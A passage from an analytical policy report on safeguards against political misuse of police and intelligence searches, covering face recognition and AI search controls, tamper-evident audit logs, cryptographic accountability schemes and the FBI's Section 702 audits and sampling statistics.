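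Still, the exemption covers the agencies that political leaders have the most reason to use. It also relies on a distinction between national security and public security that governments can blur. EU case law defines the two in similar terms and separates them mainly by how serious and immediate the threat is. A government that regards a protest movement as a threat to the state could assign the search to its security service and claim the exemption. Someone would then have to learn of the search and challenge the claim in court.

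The public knows little about what these agencies do with AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that they can probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements, and identify targets. The evidence is indirect and comes from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies were using AI for tasks from summarising to finding key information in large amounts of data. The British government put a further £330 million into its national security investment fund in 2025, partly for technologies that may include AI.

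Privacy International finds that the British government exempts intelligence agencies from many of its few rules on AI, and suspects that most other countries are similar. An agency that can map relationships can find a movement's members by starting with one known activist and working outwards, whereas the NSA in the 1960s needed other agencies to supply the names.

### Controls at each step of a search

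The table shows where a control could stop a politically motivated search and how far each control had progressed by December 2026. "Inference" means that the control follows from a rule for other kinds of data and that no agency is known to apply it to face recognition or AI search.

| Step | Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the gallery | No scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV | In force in the EU |
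| Adding a face | A recorded reason and an approval | Inference from rules on searches |
| Submitting an image | A link to a specific crime | EU law, applies from December 2027 |
| Submitting an image | No street scans by ICE | Proposal by civil liberties groups |
| Setting the threshold | A fixed limit on wrong names per search | Inference from the arithmetic |
| Checking the match | Confirmation by two people | EU law, applies from December 2027, police can be exempt |
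| Showing the name | Approval after the match and before the name appears | Inference from FBI approvals and European DNA searches |
| Recording the purpose | A case code for every search | Announced by Flock Safety for the end of 2026 |
| Running an AI agent | Treatment as a batch job | Inference from FBI rules |
| Leaving an alert on | An end date | In force for live face searches in the EU, otherwise an inference |

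**The gallery.** A small gallery protects protesters only if nobody adds them to it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police because its policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a face recognition watchlist and where to use it. The US Secret Service can now build galleries by hand from photographs it holds (Kimery, 2026, *DHS privacy assessment reveals scope of Secret Service HELIX surveillance system*). That makes sense for spotting a few people who have threatened the president, but a gallery of 200 activists would also be small and produce hardly any false matches, and it could be used to track them wherever there were cameras. Adding a face is in effect an order to keep searching for that person, so it should require at least the same reason and approval as a search.

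A rule on which images officers may search with can be easier to enforce than a rule on written reasons, because a reviewer can look at the picture. If an officer logs "criminal damage" but the photograph shows a woman holding a placard, the reviewer can see the mismatch. This requires the software to keep the original frame as well as the cropped face. The reviewer would also need to know where the image came from, because an officer could get round the rule by finding another picture of the same person.

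The number of wrong names a face search returns grows with the size of the gallery, so an agency that doubles its gallery should halve its false match rate to keep that number the same. A limit on wrong names per search would account for this better than a fixed match-score threshold. Neither this limit nor human review of the results protects a protester whom the software has correctly identified.

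Face recognition software could find the matching record but withhold the name until someone approved its release. It could check the record against a list of politicians, candidates and journalists and send any match on that list to a senior official. This would fix the rule that failed in the school board example, because the check would happen after the software identified the woman but before the officer learned who she was.

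The CBP app for local police shows that withholding details from the officer is technically easy. It reportedly displayed only whether to release the person or contact ICE. CBP designed it that way for its own purposes, and the design did not help anyone whom the officer then held for ICE.

Withholding the names of people on a protected list has drawbacks. The list would need constant updating, and a government that held a list of journalists might use it for other purposes. The officer would also learn from the delay that the face belonged to someone prominent. Ordinary marchers wouldn't be on the list, so to protect them an agency would have to withhold every name matched from a picture of a demonstration. This may take a lot of work, but an approver who received 500 sealed matches from one march would see that somebody was compiling a list of the people who attended.

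Flock's planned case code would link each search to a file. This would be useful for searches by description, which contain no name to check. But a single file on "disorder at the march" could supply a valid code for searching all 500 faces there. To keep searches narrow, the code would have to identify a specific person and a specific act.

Most of the EU's rules also don't cover searches by description. The AI Act's strictest provisions deal with biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour. A search for people in a campaign's hats uses clothing, so the ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data probably doesn't cover it. In the United States, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) argue in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a Cato Institute commentary, that Flock has built a system that can track dissenters while the law has lagged behind. An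 agency could refuse descriptions that mention placards, slogans or party symbols unless a lawyer approved them, though officers would soon learn to get around this by describing other features, such as a coat.

The FBI's rule that a lawyer must approve every batch job would also suit AI agents, but it would need adapting because an agent's list of searches doesn't exist at the start. The approver could set the question, the databases and the maximum number of searches. The software would stop at that limit, or when the agent was about to look up a person the approval didn't cover. These stops would rarely affect an officer tracing a stolen car, but if an officer asked who organised a march, the software would stop the agent before it looked up the first person it identified.

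The limit on searches has to be enforced by the database's own software, not by the agent's instructions, because an agent can misread an instruction and an officer can reword one. Each face comparison has to count separately, since the limit is meaningless if 500 comparisons count as one request. An officer could still divide a large job into many small ones, and an approver could sign a plan so broad that it permits anything. Police would also need an emergency exception, since agents are most useful when someone has to go through a lot of footage quickly, for example after a kidnapping.

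The EU requires each authorisation for a live face search to limit how long the search lasts and which area it covers. Alerts on plates and faces could also have an end date, like the FBI's 180-day approvals, and renewing one could require new facts. An alert on a robbery suspect would then end soon after police cleared him. An end date does much less when the alert was political from the start, because a few weeks is long enough to follow a candidate through the end of an election campaign.

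## Logs that record every search and cannot be altered

Reviewers can check that a lawyer approved a search, or that police cancelled an alert on a man they had cleared, only if the software recorded these actions at the time. An audit log is useful to them if its entries are detailed enough, nobody can secretly change them, and it covers every search. Of these three requirements, the FBI has had the most trouble with recording every search.

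### What each entry should hold

Two laws provide most of a model for such logs. Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016), which governs how police handle personal data, requires a log whenever someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases records in an automated system. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, "as far as possible", who looked at the data and who received it. In the United States, RISAA requires the FBI to record the search term, the date, who ran the search and the written statement of facts for each search about an American.

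Article 25 doesn't expressly require the search term. A police force could comply with a log showing that an officer consulted the vehicle register at 10.14, but not whose car the officer looked up. RISAA's rule covers the search but not what the searcher then read and passed on. A log that met both rules would hold most of the items below.

| Item in the log | What a reviewer can do with it | Where a rule or practice already exists |
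|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Question the right person | RISAA, and Article 25 as far as possible |
| Date and time | Check that the approval came first | Article 25, and RISAA for the date |
| Term or image | Compare the search with the case file | RISAA, for terms |
| Data searched | Tell a search of car records from one of intercepted messages | EU AI Act, for face searches from December 2027 |
| Reason | Test it against the rules | RISAA and Article 25 |
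| Approver | Ask whether that person really agreed | FBI software asks for a name and a date |
| Results opened | See what the searcher read | Article 25, which covers consulting data |
| Exports and recipients | Find the copies | Article 25 |

An agency that records what staff open and export can measure a mistake and partly undo it. In November 2020 a software update stopped an FBI system from deleting emails and chats that had no attachments. The FBI kept about 72 million items from several kinds of FISA surveillance past their deletion dates, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's ruling of 18 March 2025, *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion*. The bureau could establish that staff had opened 130,514 of the items after those dates and had passed on information from them 193 times. It could then begin to recall that information.

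The same records show whether staff read the results of a search. Between September and November 2024, FBI staff ran 348 searches solely for evidence of a crime and opened the contents of messages returned by 62 of them. The FISA Court used to require the government to report the second number, which is a better measure of the intrusion than the first, but its March 2025 order left that requirement out.

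Entries also need accurate labels. In 2018 Congress told agencies to record each search term that identifies an American. The FBI already logged its searches, but without marking which ones concerned Americans. When the FISA Court first objected, according to Lawfare, the government left the record-keeping rule unchanged and explained the operational consequences of changing it. On appeal, the government argued in its *FISCR U.S. Reply Brief* (2019) that the statute's plain language did not require such labels and that oversight could work without them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2019), which hears appeals from the FISA Court, ruled against the government in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*. Without the labels, nobody could have counted the searches for Americans or picked them out for closer review.

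Staff still mislabel some searches. Successive FISA Court opinions put the error rate at 5.7, 2.3 and then 7.5 per cent of the searches reviewed, though the last sample was small and one field office accounted for much of the problem. In a December 2024 quarterly report, the government counted 2,275 searches for Americans. It also found 261 cases in which staff had marked a foreigner as an American, 113 of them deliberately while updating and testing the software. Test searches should be logged under their own label so that they don't distort the totals.

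A detailed log is itself sensitive because it lists everyone the agency has looked into. Article 25 therefore lets police use logs only to check that their processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data secure and intact, and in criminal proceedings. US intelligence agencies have a related problem with *user activity monitoring*, software that records what employees do on government computers. The FBI told the FISA Court that it had not found any raw FISA material in these recordings but that they probably contain some. According to the court's 2025 opinion, the bureau had not been enforcing its training requirement for staff who can view them. In principle, someone with access to the recordings could read an American's messages there without running a search.

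### What an AI search adds

A log can record an officer's number plate search in one line. If the officer types a question instead, the software does most of the searching afterwards, so a log of the question alone would miss most of the search.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains how a search engine built on a language model works. The software converts every stored document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and indexes the lists. It converts each question the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest, often mixed with the results of an ordinary keyword search. According to the note, tools the NSA and the CIA recently received approval to use on Section 702 data probably work much like this, although the government has blacked out the descriptions.

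AI search software can return documents that contain none of the words in the question. If an analyst asks which people at a shipyard are unhappy with their employer, the software could return an American engineer's private emails, even though the question named nobody. A rule requiring the agency to record each search term that identifies an American would produce no entry for this search. Only a list of the returned messages would show that the engineer's were among them.

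The answer also depends on the version of the software. The same question can bring up different messages a month later, after an update, so a reviewer who repeats the search may not see what the analyst saw. A log of AI searches therefore needs

- the full prompt, with any image the user attached
- every search that the system generated from the prompt, with its terms and the databases it covered
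- the versions of the model and the index
- the items returned, with their ranking and scores.

One identifier should link every logged step of a search to the person who requested it. If an AI agent turns "who organised the march?" into 500 face comparisons, the log should contain the question and all 500 comparisons.

Logs should also show whether a person or the software took each action. The FBI's main Section 702 system ran standing alerts that marked messages automatically. The software that deletes old messages could treat a marked message as one that staff had reviewed and keep it longer. When lawyers looked into this, the FBI could not tell which marks had come from alerts. The FISA Court thought the harm slight because the alert in question marked messages that appeared to be empty. In a system that selects people, the same gap in the log would let an officer blame the software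 for choosing a name, and nobody could prove otherwise.

An NSA system can automatically search Section 702 data for phone numbers and addresses that the agency targets under Executive Order 12333, which governs its surveillance abroad outside FISA. It has done so without anyone confirming that each search met the query standard. The government argued that internal policy keeps those targets narrow enough for the searches to comply, and that suspending the function would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reporting. The FISA Court did not find the first argument fully supported, and ordered the government to explain whether the searches could include Americans' identifiers.

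The law review note proposes *human observability* as the threshold test for whether an automated step in Section 702 surveillance is valid. Applying this test would require a log of which results appeared on someone's screen.

### Making alterations detectable

The administrator who maintains a log can usually edit it. A *tamper-evident log* doesn't prevent edits, but it lets someone else discover them. It uses a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. If one letter of the data changes, the value changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same value.

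The simplest design is a *hash chain*.

1. The software hashes the first entry.
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It carries on in the same way, so that hash *n* = H(hash *n*−1, entry *n*), and each hash depends on every entry so far.
4. At fixed times, perhaps every hour, it sends the latest hash to a body outside the agency.

If an administrator deletes a search for a candidate's name at entry 500 of a million-entry log, recomputing the chain changes every later hash, so the last one no longer matches the copy held outside. Without that copy, the chain would offer little protection from the administrator, who could recompute the later hashes in about a second and leave a log that looked sound.

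A hash chain is an inefficient way to check a single entry. To prove that entry 500 belongs to a chain of one million, the agency must hand over the 999,500 entries that follow, nearly all of them about unrelated people. A variant that sends only a hash of each of those entries still requires about 32 megabytes of data.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then joins the eight hashes in pairs to make four, joins those to make two, and joins those to make one, the *root*. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the agency supplies the entry and three hashes: that of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker combines them in order and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰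 is 1,048,576, a log of one million entries needs

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

In a hash tree of the 12 million Flock searches that EFF obtained, each proof would need 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Storing the whole tree for a million entries takes about 64 megabytes, so even a small police department can afford one.

The root changes as the log grows, so the agency must also be able to show that today's tree contains yesterday's, unaltered, as its first part. A similar short proof shows this, using at most 21 hashes for a million entries. Web browsers already rely on this technique through Certificate Transparency, a scheme in which companies that issue the certificates that authenticate websites record them in public Merkle trees. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack evidence of an entry.

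The outside body that holds the root of a surveillance log could be a court, an inspector general or a data protection regulator. It needs no security clearance, because a 32-byte hash discloses nothing about the searches. The root could even be public. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a similar value in *The New York Times* each week, so that its customers could prove their documents had not changed. If a whistleblower keeps a copy of one log entry, an inspector can ask the agency to prove that the entry is in the tree. If the agency can't, it has removed or altered the entry.

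The root protects the log only after it has been sent outside the agency. If roots are sent hourly, an administrator has up to an hour to remove an entry. An agency could also keep two logs and send one root to the court and another to the inspector general, who would notice only if they compared them. Hashes also cannot show that an entry was false when it was written, as when two officers share a password. They can show that the log has changed, but recovering a deleted entry requires a copy stored where the administrator can't reach it.

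The known cases of misuse show little sign that anyone edited logs. The closest parallel is that NSA staff kept the Project MINARET reports out of the regular files. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because an edit to an ordinary log may leave no trace. But a Merkle tree, which makes such edits detectable, would not have helped with the main failure the FISA Court has described, because the missing entries were never made.

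### Searches that left no entry

In the FBI's main Section 702 system, an analyst who had called up a foreign target's messages could filter them by choosing one person from a list of everyone the target had corresponded with. The analyst did not have to give a reason or get approval. The drop-down version of the filter showed how often each person appeared.

An analyst who types in the email address of the shipyard engineer in the earlier example has to follow all the rules for searches about Americans. With the filter, the analyst could instead search for the foreign intelligence officer the engineer has been emailing, select the engineer from the list and read the same emails. The system would record only a search for a foreigner.

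The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports that the department's lawyers can't use the FBI's system and have found such problems by watching staff use it during visits. In February 2025 the lawyers reported to the FISA Court that selecting a participant ran a new search of the raw messages, with that person's account as the search term, rather than sorting the results of an earlier one. They could not say how often staff had done this, or whose accounts had been searched for, because the system had not been set up to record these searches.

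The lawyers judged that "most, but not necessarily all" of these searches would probably have met the query standard, since each was narrower than the search before it. They found no sign that staff had used the filter to look up politicians or journalists, or to gather evidence of ordinary crime, but without records they could not rule this out. The FBI switched the filter back on later in 2025, after rebuilding it to log each use as a query.

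In April 2024, the FBI's internal auditors began checking searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. FBI staff made some searches through a second system, however, and the auditors did not obtain its logs until March 2025.

The problem came up again in the court's next yearly ruling, dated 17 March 2026, which the government has kept secret. The judge approved the programme for another year but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to a person familiar with the ruling cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The *New York Times*, which first reported the ruling, wrote that the court reasoned that narrowing the results to one American's messages turns a search for a foreigner into a search for an American, so the stricter rules apply and the agencies must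 re-engineer their tools.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a law institute that favours a warrant requirement, draws on the press reports to argue that the FBI replaced one filter whose uses went uncounted with another, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), some coverage confused the March ruling with Senator Wyden's separate warning about a secret interpretation of the law, which concerned a different classified opinion. Wyden (2026), who has read the March ruling, told fellow senators in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights.

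The Justice Department was appealing the ruling in April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). The government's unclassified talking points said only that the court had found its approach to certain "technical capabilities" could "present deficiencies". Its arguments are not public, but the FBI's practice suggests the main one is that filtering results is not a new query. Before 2024 the bureau did not count using the participant filter as a query. Its auditors still treat sorting, "certain filtering" and searching within results as actions that follow a query and so need no new justification.

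That view has some merit. The analyst had already lawfully obtained the target's messages and could have read them all, including the engineer's, by scrolling. Filtering reduces the number of messages an analyst sees. If each sort and filter needed a lawyer's approval, staff might stop narrowing their results and read more Americans' messages than they do now.

But the stricter rules for Americans exist because an agency singles out a particular American and looks for what that person wrote. Picking the engineer's name from a list does that, unlike coming across the engineer by chance while scrolling through 4,000 messages. The court's reported reading therefore follows the purpose of the rules more closely. It also adds less work than the objection implies, because sorting by date or filtering by attachment doesn't single out anyone, and the agencies could confine the extra steps to filters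 that select a person.

### What the missing entries do to the figures

The FBI's count of 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024 excludes searches made with the filter, and the Brennan Center says the true number is probably unknowable. It argues that, if press accounts of the 2026 ruling are right, the 2025 figures for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA are also incomplete.

The reported compliance rates, which are above 98 per cent, have the same weakness, because reviewers can only examine searches that left a record. In the year after RISAA, reviewers examined 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 had broken a rule. Suppose staff had also used the filter on Americans 9,000 times. Even if every one of those searches had met the query standard, all would have lacked the approval, written reason and record that the law requires. The share of searches that followed every rule would then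 have been about 50 per cent, not 98.6.

The real number could be much smaller. Filters on messages between foreigners wouldn't count, and nothing indicates that analysts used the tool to avoid the rules rather than to save time. The searches that reviewers could see did improve. But the total number of searches for Americans in this period, and the number that broke the rules, remain unknown.

A more reliable design puts the log where the data is stored instead of on the search screen. The database would not release a message to any tool until it had written a log entry, so a programmer could not accidentally add a filter that bypassed the log. Auditors could then compare the messages staff opened with the recorded searches. A message opened without a matching search would point to an unlogged tool. Auditors could also test every button in a new version of the software on dummy data to check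 that each one produced an entry, instead of waiting for a lawyer to notice a gap while looking over an analyst's shoulder.

### Proving compliance without opening the log

Reviewers inside the government can read the FBI's log, but the public can't and has to trust the totals that the reviewers publish. Cryptographers have proposed schemes to let outsiders check facts about a secret log without seeing its contents.

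A *commitment* lets an agency show later that it hasn't changed a document, without publishing the document now. The agency joins the document to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. The random number prevents anyone from finding the contents by hashing every likely name and comparing the results. The agency can't later produce a different document that matches the published hash.

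A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker verify that a statement about sealed contents is true without learning anything else about them. For an FBI search, the statement might be that the approval in one envelope and the search in another contain the same term, and that the approval came no more than 180 days before the search.

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several bodies compute a joint result without showing each other their figures. Say three courts issued 4, 7 and 2 surveillance orders and want to publish only the total. The first court splits its 4 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 4, such as 31, −50 and 23, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. In the same way, the second splits 7 into −12, 40 and −21, and the third splits 2 into 9, 15 and −22. Each court then adds the numbers it holds, which gives 28, 5 and −20. These add up to 13, the correct total,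 and no court has learned another's figure.

Frankle and colleagues (2018) combined all of these in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. Judges in the US federal courts often seal surveillance orders and bar technology companies from telling the customers concerned. In the paper's system, the judge who signs an order publishes a commitment to it on a public ledger. The investigators then commit to their request to the company, and the company commits to its response. Each adds a zero-knowledge proof that its step is consistent with the others, for instance that the company handed over data on no more accounts than the judge allowed. If a court later unseals the order, anyone can check it against the original commitment. The courts produce national statistics by multi-party computation that follows the court hierarchy. A prototype ran efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary.

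The proofs in such systems are typically a few hundred bytes long and take milliseconds to check. Making them takes much longer, and the time grows with the complexity of the statement being proved. If each proof took a minute to make, the FBI's roughly thirty searches a day for Americans would require half an hour of computing, and the Flock network's roughly 40,000 searches a day would require about 28 computers running around the clock. That is affordable, though police would have to agree on what the proofs should show. Some kinds of proof also depend on secret numbers generated when the system is set up. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the agency should not generate them alone.

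Other work deals with secret rules. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), a paper on police access to locked devices, summarises a system by Goldwasser and colleagues that uses zero-knowledge proofs to let the public audit secret data collection under FISA. A protocol by Kroll could let an outsider check that an agency applies the same secret rule to everybody. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes how it works. The authority publishes a commitment to its secret rule. For each person it decides about, it then posts commitments to that person's data and to the outcome on a log that nobody can overwrite, with a proof that applying the committed rule to the data gives that outcome. People who think the authority used the wrong data about them can take their own data and the authority's signed message to a judge, who can settle the dispute.

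In principle, this would stop an agency from applying a looser test to one party's donors than to the other's. It works only for rules a computer can apply, such as "no approval older than 180 days", and not for rules like "specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence".

These proofs would not have exposed the FBI's filter either. The bureau's rules did not count use of the filter as a query, so it could truthfully have proved that every query had a reason and an approval. To cover such cases, the system has to prevent staff from reading data until the access has been logged. In earlier work, Kroll and colleagues use multi-party computation to execute a warrant request privately while keeping it open to audit. An agency could apply the idea by encrypting its stored data and dividing the key among, for example, itself, a court and an inspector general. Nobody could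 read any of the data until all the holders had contributed their parts of the key, and each holder would have its own list of when it had done so.

Splitting the decryption key among several holders works well for records that investigators request one person at a time, such as a named customer's phone bills, but much less well for Section 702 data. Software has to read all the Section 702 messages to index them for searching by content or meaning, and once the agency has a readable index, its staff no longer need the other keyholders.

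Searches for people not yet identified are even harder. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) addresses one kind, *contact chaining*, in which investigators start from a known suspect and work outwards through phone records. Its protocols use encryption to protect the privacy of people caught up in the process. An insider with a political motive might also alter the phone company's data to incriminate someone. The paper leaves open how to stop a rogue agent from doing this, but suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help.

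*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* also summarises another group of proposals, which would make each decryption require a lot of computing power, in the hope that the expense will limit mass surveillance. If reading one person's messages cost $1,000, a batch search of 19,000 donors could cost up to $19 million, but an official could still read a single candidate's messages for $1,000.

No police force or intelligence agency is publicly known to use any of these cryptographic systems. If the FBI's approval form and search tool shared a database, ordinary software could check much of what these systems could prove about the FBI. That check would have caught the searches that nobody had approved, the expired approvals and most of the mistyped terms. The cryptography is worth its added complexity mainly when people who are not allowed to see the log have reason to doubt those who are.

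A log that cannot be altered doesn't show why an official ran a search. It can prove only how the entries people typed into the system are connected, so a false reason passes as easily as a true one. For the FBI's search of 19,000 campaign donors, a perfect system could have confirmed that the analyst gave a reason before seeing the results, but not that the reason fitted only eight of the search terms. Someone had to look at the evidence about each donor to establish that.

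Sealing the record prevents people from later changing the reason they gave for a search. Officers in Texas who logged "protest veh" as their reason could not replace it with an offence after a reporter asked about it. A reviewer two years later can compare the case file with the reason the officer gave on the day of the search.

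## Reviewing the logs to find misuse

A sealed log preserves the evidence of misuse, but someone still has to review it. Reviewers can read every search, read a sample, or use software to pick out suspicious ones. The number of searches limits which methods are practical. In the year after RISAA, the FBI logged about 175 searches a week for Americans in Section 702 data, few enough for a small team to read. Police run roughly 40,000 searches a day on Flock's licence-plate network, and reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time.

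### Reading a sample

Before RISAA, Justice Department lawyers checked the FBI's searches by sampling. Suppose reviewers pick a fraction *f* of all searches at random, and one employee has run *k* improper ones. Each improper search escapes with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that reviewers pick at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With a random 5 per cent sample and five improper searches, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23 per cent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

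| Improper searches by one person | 1% sample | 5% sample | 20% sample | 50% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling the logs is more likely to catch repeated misuse than a single improper search. A 5 per cent sample would almost certainly have included a search by the Milwaukee officer who searched for two plates 179 times, but an official who looks up a candidate once has a 95 per cent chance of being missed.

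The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise an improper search when they see one. The NSA's record suggests they often don't, since audits caught only four of its 12 known offenders. If reviewers recognise only one in three of the improper searches they check, the 23 per cent falls to about 8 per cent.

The Justice Department reviewed searches in blocks of time rather than drawing them one at a time. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency that examines counterterrorism programmes, explains in its 2026 report on Section 702 that the department's lawyers usually reviewed twenty to thirty field offices and looked at about 90 days of searches in each. They reviewed some of the smaller offices only once every four years, which covers about 6 per cent of the time. If an analyst in such an office ran five improper searches in a single week, the review would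 include either all five or none, so the chance of catching the analyst would also be about 6 per cent. Drawing the same share of searches at random would raise that chance to 27 per cent.

The lawyers discovered the unlogged message filter by visiting offices and watching staff work, and no sample of logged searches would have revealed it.

Reviewing a sample of searches is a better way to measure error rates than to catch the people who misuse the system. The FBI's internal auditors found that compliance rose from 82 to 96 per cent, based on samples of 2,159 and 558 searches. If the samples were random, each figure is accurate to within about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the rise. But the second sample included only 446 searches for Americans, from a period in which the FBI ran at least 223,041. If someone had made five improper searches for Americans in that period, the chance that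 the sample included any of them would have been about 1 per cent.

Even the error rate from a clustered sample can be misleading. Reviewers put the FBI's error rate at 5.29 per cent for the six months to May 2024, but it would have been 1.61 per cent without the mistakes of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

### Reading every search

RISAA required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every FBI search labelled as being about an American. The department's lawyers work faster than that and start each week on the previous week's searches. Speed matters for catching political misuse, because a reviewer who used the full 180 days might not read a September search until the following March, months after a November election.

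The lawyers review logs that the FBI sends them, and the bureau's internal auditors review the same searches separately. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the auditors check, among other things, whether the named approver had authority to approve, whether the search term matches the one on the approval form, and whether the user applied the limits a lawyer had agreed to. If they find a discrepancy, they email the user and copy a lawyer.

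In the first year, the department's lawyers read roughly 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke a rule, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. Of those 127, 68 failed the query standard, mostly because of typing errors. Three field offices reported four more improper searches themselves. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a slightly higher compliance rate of 98.9 per cent.

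When reviewers read everything, the fraction *f* is 1, and the chance of catching misuse depends only on whether a reader sees through a false reason. The lawyers' published findings for that year describe mistakes and missing paperwork, but no searches made out of jealousy or political spite. The FBI also told Congress that between June 2023 and November 2024, all the improper searches it reviewed were connected to an investigation. Perhaps nobody abused the system, but an analyst with a real case on foreign influence could have added a candidate's name, invented a tip to justify it, and passed review.

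A reviewer could test for this by asking to see the evidence behind the written reason. Checking all 9,089 searches this way would be slow, but lawyers could read every search and demand the underlying documents for a random 5 per cent. An analyst who invented one tip would probably still go undetected, but the risk of being caught would grow with each further invention.

Critics doubt that the full review has achieved much. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that the audit requirement was potentially useful but had not proved so in practice. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, accepts in written testimony that official reports suggest a lower rate of violations, but adds an "enormous caveat" about the unlogged filter, which had been in the FBI's system since 2014. PCLOB thinks the filter probably did minimal harm to privacy,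 since it nearly always returned messages that the analyst's first search had already found. Laperruque seems too harsh about ordinary errors, because the review finds them and reports them to the FISA Court, but he may be right about deliberate misuse.

The review also has drawbacks. Both teams may question the same employee about the same search, and witnesses told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" discouraged some staff from searching at all. The department has heard anecdotally that some FBI staff read through Section 702 messages by hand instead of running a search. That would be slower and would leave no entry in the search log for a reviewer to check.

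The FBI has too few internal auditors to take over from the Justice Department's lawyers, who read every search for an American. During the inspector general's review, the auditors' national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts empty. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped the FBI from filling them. The inspector general recommended that the lawyers continue reading every search and that the auditors look at something else.

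### Whether the audit duty continues

RISAA's audit duty was to end on 20 April 2026, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these searches. Congress extended Section 702 twice that month, through *House Bill 8322* (2026) and *S. 4465* (2026). Both laws dealt only with the surveillance authority's end date and the transition afterwards, so the legal duty to audit has expired. The FBI can keep running these searches until the current certification runs out in March 2027.

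The Justice Department's lawyers may well still be reviewing every FBI search for Americans. The inspector general urged them to continue even if the legal requirement ended, and the FBI replied in September 2025 that it would keep working with them to review all such searches. The FISA Court also still oversees the orders that remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the department must still report any violations it finds. But it is unclear whether the full review has continued since April, and the department could return to checking only a sample without breaking RISAA.

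### Searches that the full review misses

The full review covers only searches that the user labelled as being about an American. The lawyers still only sample the rest. After RISAA they checked a random sample of 498 searches labelled as foreign from across the FBI, and another 10,667 from 18 field offices and one headquarters division. Of these 11,165 searches, 66 were really about Americans, and one user ran 37 of those.

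That is about 1 in 170 searches, but the true rate is uncertain. The field offices weren't selected at random, and the lawyers found only two mislabelled searches in the random sample of 498, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 70.

A dishonest analyst can also avoid the full review by labelling an American as a foreigner. Justice Department lawyers read every search labelled as being about an American, but they only sample the others. They plan to review most field offices every three or four years, and each review covers 60 to 90 days, so a mislabelled search has a 4 to 8 per cent chance of falling within the period reviewed. The FBI-wide samples add a little to that.

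The FBI's auditors would therefore do better to review foreign-labelled searches than to spend time duplicating the lawyers' work, as they do now. They had already begun an audit of such searches from April to October 2024. Software could narrow the job by picking out those whose terms are American phone numbers, Social Security numbers or passport numbers. It would miss many email addresses, which don't show the owner's nationality.

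### Letting software pick the suspects

Software can check every entry in a large log at almost no cost, but because misuse is rare, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose 2,000 people can search a database, which is near the middle of the range for the FBI's Section 702 users, and five of them misuse it. A program that flags 80 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag four misusers and about 40 innocent people.

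- Misusers flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Others flagged: 1,995 × 0.02 ≈ 40

The program flags about 44 people, of whom 4 are guilty, and misses one other misuser. Although the program sounds accurate, anyone it flags is about ten times more likely to be innocent than guilty.

An agency that treated a flag as an accusation would wrongly accuse 40 people to catch four. The flags are still useful for choosing which files to read, since reading 44 is far easier than reading 2,000. But if the program runs every week and its mistakes fall at random, about 65 per cent of innocent staff will be flagged at least once in a year, and managers will start to ignore the flags.

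In practice, the software would wrongly flag the same people week after week. It looks for unusual behaviour, so it flags people with unusual jobs, such as the FBI staff who mislabelled searches while testing the system, or the user who kept searching for junk mail.

Political misuse is harder to detect, because one search during working hours with a plausible reason is hardly unusual. If the program detects only 20 per cent of political misusers, about one in 41 of the people it flags is a misuser.

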